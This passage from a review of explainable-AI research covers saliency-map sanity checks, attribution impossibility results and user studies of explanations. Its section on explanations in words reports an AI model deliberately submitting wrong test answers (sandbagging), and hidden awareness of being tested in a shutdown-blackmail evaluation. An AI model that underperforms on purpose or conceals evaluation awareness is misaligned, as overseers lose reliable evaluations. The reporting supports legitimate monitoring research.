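Even an easy check does not help if people do not carry it out. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people engage with explanations. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. It listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

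When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so participants could have caught the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph, but they rarely did. On these meals, people working without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away.

Three other designs used "cognitive forcing", which interrupts people's quick judgements so that they think about the problem. Participants had to click a button to see the advice, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. With these designs, they found the right ingredient on 27% of the meals the AI got wrong. The share of wrong AI choices they accepted fell from 64% to 48%.

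But over all meals, their accuracy at finding the ingredient barely changed, at 57% compared with 56%. The averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% on the meals the AI got right. Those meals were three times as common, so this loss cancelled most of the 19-point gain on the meals the AI got wrong. People became more sceptical in general but not much better at telling good advice from bad.

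The designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental work get better at choosing the whole replacement when the AI was wrong, but other participants showed no significant improvement on that measure. Participants also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they were using the designs they trusted more and preferred. Buçinca and colleagues did not include AI-only support, so their experiment shows the effect of how people receive an explanation, but not whether the explanation itself helped.

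### Learning from outcomes

Users who cannot check individual predictions may still learn over many cases when to trust the model, but only if they find out the correct answer after each decision (outcome feedback). For instance, a doctor who gets biopsy results might notice that the classifier is usually wrong when its heatmap highlights the edge of the scan.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for such an effect in 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected for an earlier meta-analysis. They used a meta-regression, which tests whether features of studies predict the size of their results. Their outcome was the standardised mean difference between the performance of people working with AI and that of the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

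When participants had explanations but no feedback, the difference was −0.31 (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11), so people with AI did clearly worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. When participants had both explanations and feedback, the difference was +0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. The estimated gap between the two kinds of study was 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). In studies without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback made a difference.

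This suggests that feedback helps people use explanations, but the evidence is thin. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none of them compared people who got it with people who didn't. Studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Only three of the ten reported how participants changed over time, so the data cannot show that learning caused the difference. These results are too weak to support Berger and colleagues' conclusion that explanations help people and AI together outperform either alone only when people can learn from feedback. Also, in the large mazes, highlighted paths reduced overreliance even though participants got feedback only during training.

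Feedback may also be hard to get outside the laboratory. A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan, and a doctor may wait months to find out whether a patient had a tumour.

### Users who could check without help

One objection to the conditional view is that someone who can easily check a prediction may not need an explanation. In the small mazes, highlighted paths made no difference. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found something similar when 19 undergraduates judged whether a language model had answered competition maths problems correctly. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the problem and the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. With so few students, the drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

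The reply is that an explanation can itself make a prediction easier to check. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but following a highlighted path takes seconds. An explanation's usefulness depends on how much effort it saves compared with checking unaided. Zhu and colleagues' results with language models as judges fit this reply. When the models had to judge an answer without reasoning first, they were right 55% of the time without the justification and 85% of the time with it.

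This reply saves the theory but narrows its scope. Explanations should help most on tasks that are hard to do and easy to check, but many tasks for which people want explainable AI, such as predicting reoffending, are not like that. More accurate models may not help either. When Zhu and colleagues compared seven language models, the more accurate ones tended to give justifications that made their wrong answers harder to detect.

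Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, state the reply mathematically and then challenge Fok and Weld. They prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction can't improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has both, because it adds no information. Such a reasoner would immediately see the way through any maze. Explanations can therefore help only people who don't use all the information in front of them, though in practice this includes everyone.

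But explanations can also help such people without letting them check a prediction. For example, a note that the model is unreliable on blurred scans could lead a doctor to rely more on their own knowledge. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations can be useful without being verifiable.

Fok and Weld class the explanations in an experiment on fake hotel reviews as uncheckable, yet a reanalysis found that they raised participants' accuracy. Heatmaps over the text raised it by about 10 percentage points, and similar reviews raised it by about 8. But heatmaps that highlighted random words, which cannot help anyone judge a review, raised it by about 7, with a margin of error that overlaps the others. The model was much more accurate than the participants, so the highlights may have helped simply by persuading people to follow it.

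## Whether the explanation is true of the network

Heatmaps that highlighted random words helped people judge hotel reviews almost as much as real heatmaps did, so better decisions do not prove that an explanation is true of the network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) points out that nobody knows what the correct saliency map looks like, so researchers test an explanation by changing the image, the network or the training data and checking whether the explanation responds as a true one should.

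### Changing the image

If a heatmap shows what a prediction depends on, removing the brightest areas should sharply lower the probability of the predicted class. A deletion test blacks out the top 10% of pixels in the heatmap, runs the network again and records the probability of the original class. It then does the same with 20%, and so on up to 90%. The area under the resulting curve is the heatmap's score. Suppose the probability of "tumour" starts at 0.95, and blacking out the top 10% lowers it to 0.30 with one heatmap and 0.85 with another. The prediction depends much more on the pixels ranked highest by the first heatmap than on those ranked highest by the second.

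No scan in the training data had black blocks in the middle of the brain, so the probability may fall because the evidence is gone or because the picture no longer looks like a brain scan. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, tried to limit this problem by covering each region with a blurred copy of itself. That looks more natural but leaves some of the evidence in place. Elisha and colleagues used black pixels and report that blur, noise and other fillings led to the same trends. The choice may therefore matter little for comparing methods, although all these fillings are unnatural in some way.

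A gentler test is to change the image so slightly that the network's output hardly moves, and check whether the heatmap stays the same. Bhusal and colleagues compared the change in the map with the change in the output for their three kinds of network, using 1,000 images per dataset that all three had classified correctly. For gradient maps of clothing pictures, the score (lower is more stable) was 11.0 for the normal network, 13.1 after adversarial training and 11.8 with smoothing added. The normal network was the most stable in all six comparisons, across two explanation methods and three datasets, even though students had trusted its maps least.

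An unstable map can still be true of the network. If the steepness of the score varies a lot between neighbouring images, a faithful gradient map has to vary with it. Bhusal and colleagues show that, for a single-layer network, the map can change more when the network's function is more curved. But users will find it hard to act on a reason that changes when the scan has a little more noise, even if the reason is accurate each time.

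### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same throughout cannot have depended on that learning, and nobody could use it to find a fault in the network.

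"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested a large photograph classifier and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when the trained network was replaced with a random one. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, produced almost the same map for both networks. So did Guided Grad-CAM, whose maps had helped online workers pick the more accurate of two networks in Selvaraju and colleagues' test. The maps from these two methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines whatever is in a picture without using a network or training data. A user could therefore take an outline of a bird as a sensible reason for the answer "bird" even if the network had learned nothing.

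In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised over 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, while Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how similarity was measured. After several blocks of layers were randomised, the bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their attributions was still similar. But when the signs of the attributions were included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image can remain visible in the map even when the gradients change. A map that shows only the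 size of the attributions hides their signs, which did change when the network was randomised.

Other researchers soon questioned the test itself. Binder and colleagues showed that pure noise passes it. The usual measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. For a patch at the same position in maps A and B, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

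where μ is the patch's average, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Suppose both variances are 0.05 and C₂ is 0.001. For identical patches, the second fraction is 0.101/0.101 = 1. For unrelated patches the covariance is zero, so it is 0.001/0.101, or about 0.01. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Some of the success of gradient maps may therefore come from their noise.

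Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should stay partly the same in the early stages of the test. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful map therefore leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more similar. They found the same effect in the outputs of ResNet-34, a network with connections that carry signals past some layers unchanged. After they randomised a layer, the network's scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones, so much of its behaviour had not changed.

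The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks* used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. In a photograph of a single bird, by contrast, a method that outlines everything will highlight the bird. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, among the methods it tested, all those that leave gradients unmodified responded to random weights, which agrees with the original result.

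Failing the test is still a serious warning, but a pass is only weak evidence that an explanation is true of the network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomising its new image network and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but random dots would also have produced low similarity.

### Planting a shortcut in the training data

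Researchers can build a faulty network on purpose, so that they know part of what a true explanation of it should show. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For a network that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to the training images of children before puberty. They trained other networks on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on one of these shortcuts, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class paired with the shortcut in training, and normal if fewer than 10% did.

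They then compared heatmaps by structural similarity (SSIM). On tagged hand X-rays, the faulty network's maps scored 0.65 to 0.67 for three gradient methods, and 0.81 for Guided Backpropagation, against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. So the heatmaps did highlight the tag. But the normal network's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal map, although this network ignored the tag. A user could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it relied on the tag too. None of the methods reliably revealed a network's reliance on background blur.

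Users who do not suspect a tag may only look at images without one. On those images, the three gradient methods produced maps for the faulty and normal networks with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no one would notice the fault from the maps. By their own rule of thumb, though, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But a hospital has only one network, and no normal version to compare it with.

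They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend dog classifiers for use. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The explanations were SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept scores from TCAV, or the training images with the most influence on a prediction. The table gives the median answers.

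| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. But even without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV users rated it one point below the normal network, while people with no explanation rated both networks 4. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough on their own to stop anyone from using the network. The students in the husky experiment noticed the snow without a warning, but they had also seen the classifier make mistakes.

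Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations do contain information about whether a network is faulty, but people cannot see it. For each of three shortcuts (a small square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on simple images. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation whether a network was faulty. On networks it had never seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, against 50% for guessing. With heatmaps, it was right at least 84% of the time on images of the affected class that did not contain the shortcut.

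They also criticised the similarity scores in the earlier study. In a test with artificial heatmaps, ideal ones scored 1.000 for detecting a known shortcut and random ones scored 0.965, so a high score could be almost meaningless. Their own measure gave the ideal heatmaps 82% and the random ones 51%. But their classifier was trained on thousands of explanations from networks with the same shortcut. A doctor has no such collection and does not know which shortcut to look for, so the result is more useful for designing automatic checks than for defending heatmaps as they are.

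### When methods and tests disagree

How well a method does depends on the test. In Binder and colleagues' deletion test, Guided Backpropagation did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, although it had failed the randomisation test. The table lists these results alongside those for the tagged hand X-rays.

| Method | Does the map change with random weights? | Deletion test with blur | Match with the tag, faulty network | Match with the tag, normal network |
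|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Yes | Worse | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | Mainly the signs | Worse | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly | Better | 0.81 | 0.61 |

Guided Backpropagation was best at finding a printed tag and also raised the most false alarms, possibly because such a tag is full of sharp edges. Choosing a method by its test results therefore requires deciding which test to trust.

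Checking whether several methods agree does not solve this. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM can agree because both trace edges. How much two maps agree also depends on the measure, as the result for signed and unsigned Integrated Gradients shows. For the earlier two-region scan, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all rank region 1 first, so their rankings agree perfectly, even though SHAP gives that region 75% of the credit and the other two each give it 67%.

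### What the impossibility theorem says

A main advantage claimed for Integrated Gradients and SHAP is completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness can make attributions useless for predicting how the score would change if a feature were slightly different, as people often use them to do. They cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results, an inference that is not valid in general.

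A network with one input shows why. Suppose it computes a risk score, f, from blood pressure, scaled so that 0 is the average. The patient's value is 3 and the baseline is 0. Blood pressure is the only feature, so its attribution has to be the whole change in the score, f(3) − f(0). Here are three possible networks, with straight lines between the points.

| Network | f(0) | f(2) | f(3) | f(4) | Attribution | Score between 2 and 4 |
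|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | Rises |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Falls |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | Rises |

A and B give the patient the same attribution, but slightly lower blood pressure would reduce the risk score in A and increase it in B. A and C behave identically around the patient but give opposite attributions. The attribution depends on the score at 0, which the network's behaviour between 2 and 4 does not restrict.

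The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average score over the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that the baseline puts some weight on values outside the range the user is asking about, just as 0 lies outside 2 to 4. Its second assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the patient with any function made of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption for behaviour made of straight pieces, such as rising or falling. A class of only linear models does not, and for linear models the attributions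 give the right answer.

Now take any rule that looks only at a feature's attribution and decides whether the score rises or falls nearby. Let specificity be the probability that the rule answers "rises" when that is true, and sensitivity the probability that it answers "falls" when that is true, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The proof constructs one model whose output rises near the patient and one whose output falls, then adjusts both models farther from the patient until they have the same attribution, as A and B do. The rule therefore receives the same number in both cases. If it returns "falls" with probability p, its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p. Their sum is at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves (0.5 + 0.5), so no rule can beat guessing. For networks with many features, the constructed models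 use only one of them, and linearity ensures that this feature gets the same attribution as in the one-feature case. The same argument works for any other pair of behaviours, such as "changes" and "stays flat".

The theorem is about the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on the networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted if the network's score was sensitive to the feature and in which direction it changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was near chance on images. The image results matter less to users, because each feature was a single pixel and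 people look at whole areas of a heatmap.

Several things remain possible. A complete attribution is still a correct division of the score's distance from the baseline, for anyone who wants to know that. The gradient correctly identifies whether a score is sensitive to a feature if the change is small enough. And a user can always change the feature and run the network again, which is what a "what if" display does. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that n runs at random values can detect dependence on one feature without false alarms, with

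sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the range tested, ε is the smallest change in the score worth detecting, and L is the steepest slope the network can have. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Under the same conditions, checking ten pixels of a watermark together takes roughly 20,000 runs to reach 90%.

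### Questions that need a comparison

Most saliency maps cannot help a doctor choose between tumour and abscess, as the earlier example showed. Elisha and colleagues add that the usual tests miss this problem because they follow the probability of only one class. In the two-region scan, blacking out region 1 lowers the tumour score from 2 to 0, so a map that ranks this region first does well in a deletion test. But the tumour's lead over the abscess stays at 0.5, whereas blacking out region 2 instead puts the abscess ahead.

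Their alternative test takes a map that supposedly shows why a network preferred class B to class A, deletes the highlighted areas and measures the change in A's probability minus B's. If the map is right, this difference should increase. They propose other tests for questions about whole groups of classes, such as dogs. These tests still create unnatural images by deleting pixels, but they at least check the answer to the question the user asked.

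### Explanations in words

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, but like the text generator in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, it may produce explanations that only sound right. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes cases where this reasoning did not match what the model did, taken from a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. One model listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning, then submitted only five answers and deliberately made two of them wrong. These individual cases don't show how often such mismatches happen.

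Another approach translates the model's activations into text instead of relying on what the model writes about itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, does this with two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation, a long list of numbers, into a description. The second has to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

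Researchers at Anthropic used the method to check the model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one scenario, the model could have blackmailed an engineer who planned to shut it down. It did not, and its reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test, but the translated activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". According to The Decoder, the translations showed signs of such suspicion more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model hardly ever expressed it in most of them.

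Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that a description is true. The two copies could come to use certain phrases as a code that lets them reconstruct the numbers but means something else to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not explicitly reward faithful or interpretable text, but they found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. They also ran a test similar to planting a shortcut, in which AI agents had to investigate a model that its developers had deliberately misaligned. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than agents with other tools. Even a correct description shows only what information an activation contains, which the model may not have used in its answer.

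Such tools are becoming more important because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect activations directly. Partly for the same reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards tools that can help with safety soon. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one such tool, which reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. Its main change is to discard groups of activations that produce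 poor readings, and in early tests it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably.

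## Whether users understand the network better

An explanation can be true of a network and still leave people unable to predict the network's output. Researchers use simulation tests to check whether people can make these predictions. Ratings, such as those Herm and colleagues collected from medical students, measure only how good an explanation seems. But people can do well in a simulation test without understanding the network, so the results depend heavily on the test's design.

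### Designing a fair test

People can predict a network's output without understanding the network. If a network is right on 90% of brain scans, a radiologist who has never seen the network but diagnoses every scan correctly will predict its output 90% of the time. An explanation can also reveal the network's output. For example, if a LIME display includes the predicted probability, a participant only has to read it.

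Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to rule out both shortcuts. They chose test cases so that the network was right on only half of them, so someone who always gave the true answer would score 50%. In the forward tests, they explained different cases from the ones participants had to predict. Participants studied 16 cases with the network's predictions, predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases, studied the first 16 again with explanations, and then predicted its output for the new cases again. In the counterfactual tests, participants saw a case and the network's prediction, and had to predict the output for an edited version of the case, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

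The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One network judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive, and another predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME, the experiment covered four kinds of explanation:

- *Anchor*: a rule that almost guarantees the prediction, such as the presence of a certain word
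- *decision boundary*: a series of small edits that leads to the opposite prediction
- *prototype*: the most similar known case, with the features that make it similar
- *composite*: LIME and the three explanations above, shown together

Without explanations, participants predicted about 71% of outputs correctly on the income data and 63% on the reviews. The table shows how many percentage points they gained with each kind of explanation. It also gives their average ratings, from 1 to 7, of how well the explanation showed the reasons for a prediction.

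| Explanation | Gain, income | Rating, income | Gain, reviews | Rating, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 11.3 | 5.36 | 1.0 | 4.78 |
| Anchor | 5.0 | 4.99 | 1.7 | 3.86 |
| Decision boundary | 5.3 | 4.61 | −1.9 | 3.85 |
| Prototype | 1.7 | 4.20 | 3.7 | 4.45 |
| Composite | 0.3 | 5.10 | 3.8 | 4.47 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal regrouped the same answers by type of test, they found one more significant result, a gain of 9.5 points for prototypes in the counterfactual tests. Twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one such result by chance, so two are weak evidence. The prototype method also uses its own network, which classifies each case by its closest prototype, so it is not a typical post-hoc explanation. But most of the margins of error were around 10 points, so some of the other methods may have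 produced gains that the experiment was too small to detect.

The ratings predicted these gains poorly. The composite explanation had the second-highest rating on the income data but the smallest gain. Hase and Bansal also compared individual ratings with individual answers. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points on the reviews and between −2.6 and 5.3 points on the income data, so the connection may be modest or absent.

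### Predicting an image network

Saliency maps did slightly better in an experiment with 64 people who had a technical background. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked them to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each prediction, participants could study 12 similar photographs with the network's results, some of which were wrong. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12 photographs, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were asked about. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network until every pixel has a share.

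People with maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them. On 14 photographs, that is less than one extra correct prediction per person. The maps did not change how confident people were.

Participants failed to predict most of the network's mistakes. They expected it to be right on 67% of the photographs, but the researchers had chosen a set on which it was right only 43% of the time. Participants predicted 79% of its correct results, 47% of the cases where it reported an animal that was not there, and 37% of the cases where it missed one. In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give 49% and 44% for these two kinds of mistake. Those figures fit the overall score of the group with maps, so they probably describe that group alone. If so, the maps helped people almost entirely with predicting the network's mistakes, though people with maps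 still predicted fewer than half of them. The researchers warn that their experiment was not designed to compare different kinds of result.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test with a stricter design. They objected that Hase and Bansal's participants had always seen the cases without explanations first, so practice could have improved their second attempt. In their own experiments, each person saw only one kind of explanation or none. Another group saw a placebo, a map that highlights whatever stands out in an image without using the network.

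The experiments drew on 1,150 online participants, and the main results cover 723 of them. Each person went through three rounds, studying five images with the network's predictions and then predicting its output for seven new images without explanations. There were three tasks:

- *huskies and wolves*, with a network that relied on the background, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment
- *leaves* from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape
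- *kit foxes and red foxes*, which the network often confused

The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three rounds.

| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Placebo map | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Input gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
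| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the image) | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Colin and colleagues define an explanation's utility as the accuracy of people trained with it divided by the accuracy of people trained without it. For Grad-CAM on the huskies and wolves, this is 82.5/61.6, or about 1.34. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad all produced significant gains on this task. The placebo produced no gain, so the improvement cannot have come just from having a picture to look at.

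On the leaves, the significant gains came from the input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. These gains are harder to interpret because the participants were not botanists, and a map that helped them tell the two plant families apart would have raised their scores even if they had learned nothing specific to the network. On the foxes, no method helped. People who trained with Grad-CAM scored six points lower than people who trained without explanations, though the differences on this task were not significant.

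### Where the network looked and what it found there

The husky network used the background, so people could learn nearly everything they needed from a heatmap that highlighted the snow. A heatmap that highlights a fox's ear is less useful, because saliency maps show which part of an image affected the network's output but not which feature of that part mattered. Someone who knows only that the ear mattered cannot predict how the network will classify another fox, even though that fox also has ears.

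Colin and colleagues checked this account against two alternatives, that the fox maps failed because they were unfaithful or because they were too complicated. The fox maps did not do badly in deletion tests, as unfaithful maps should, and on the other two tasks the least useful methods were among those with the best deletion scores. The fox maps were also no more complicated than the others, judging by their file size after standard image compression. Maps helped less the more alike the highlighted areas looked in the two classes, and on the foxes these areas looked very much alike with every method.

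This is good evidence for the "where but not what" account, but it comes from only three tasks, which differed in other ways too. A network that often confuses two kinds of fox may not follow any rule simple enough for a person to learn from 15 examples.

Alqaraawi and colleagues describe other things that a saliency map leaves out. It cannot highlight contrast or lighting, which are properties of the whole image. It also does not show how far the score would fall if a highlighted part were missing. When the network fails to recognise a horse, the map is nearly blank, because there is little evidence to highlight and the map cannot show what evidence was missing.

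Maps can also draw attention away from features such as background and colour. When participants listed what they thought the network responded to, those with maps mentioned these features less often than those without, and more often named parts of the animal, such as legs, tail or outline. Noticing these parts helps only if the network's next mistake is related to them.

Explanations of text can have similar gaps. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the network judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. Its prediction became negative after an edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary" and "rich with human events" to "vibrant with devoid events". Anchor had given the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for the positive prediction, so users couldn't tell from it what the network would predict without that word. LIME had listed five words with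 weights below 0.04 and a starting value of 0.91, so users had no reason to expect from the list that changing three of the words would reverse the prediction. After people had seen an explanation, only 7 of their 13 answers were correct.

### How readers fill the gaps

People often do not notice what an explanation leaves out. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, gave 200 online participants explanations of a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index. The model was either a decision tree or a logistic regression. Because these models are transparent, the researchers could ensure every explanation was true, so any misunderstanding came from the reader.

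For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One statement was about something the explanation showed, and the other was about something it did not show, so the right answer to the second was always "cannot infer". For example, one chart showed how the prediction for a patient would change with different values of BMI and glucose. Participants judged whether these were the two most influential of the seven measurements, which they could not infer because the chart had no information about the other five.

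| Explanation | Correct about what it showed |
|---|---|
| Chart of how two features change the prediction | 85% |
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

People did much worse on questions about what the explanations did not show, where the correct answer was "cannot infer". With counterfactuals, 39% answered correctly. With the other three types of explanation, the share was significantly lower, roughly 20% to 27% judging by the coefficients of Xuan and colleagues' regression. Random guessing among the three possible answers would have given 33%.

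In a typical mistake, many participants used the bar chart of feature importance to accept or reject a statement that higher BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The chart shows how much the model relies on each measurement, but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk. A heatmap that drops the signs of its gradients can lead users to make the same mistake.

Participants who were right about what an explanation showed were more confident than those who were wrong. But for statements that nobody could judge from the explanation, participants who wrongly gave a definite answer were more confident than those who saw that they could not know. This second difference was significant for the bar chart and for the model itself.

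Xuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the explanations people understand most easily are also the ones they misread most. The bar chart and the two-feature chart were easy to follow and often misread, but people misread the model itself about as often, and it was the hardest of the four to follow. Only counterfactuals clearly differed from the rest. Also, 79% of the participants reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning.

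The "illusion of explanatory depth" is psychologists' term for believing that one understands something much more deeply than one does. A person may feel sure they know how a zip works until someone asks for the details. Xuan and colleagues cite a study by Chromik and colleagues in which users overestimated what they had learned from local feature attributions and drew conclusions about the whole model from single predictions. When people rate their own understanding, their ratings are likely to reflect this illusion because nothing has yet tested what they know.

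Ratings still have some value. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, people rated the two charts as the easiest explanations to understand, and they did understand the visible content of those two best. Their ratings reflected how well they could read the display, but not whether they knew its limits.

### Preferences that change with the task

Users' preferences can reverse when they move from studying a system to using it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people 24 photographs of meals with advice from a simulated AI, which judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right on 75% of the meals, and its explanation was either four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

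In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content of each meal and predicted the AI's decision. They were right 64% of the time with either type of explanation. Someone who ignored the explanations and assumed the AI was always right would have scored 75%. Most participants (62%) preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, and most (58%) trusted the AI more when it gave them.

In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, some with the AI's help. Of those who saw both explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 65% trusted the AI more when it showed those lists. But the lists were worse at helping people catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% of the time with similar meals.

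| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred when predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred when judging the meals | 37% | 63% |
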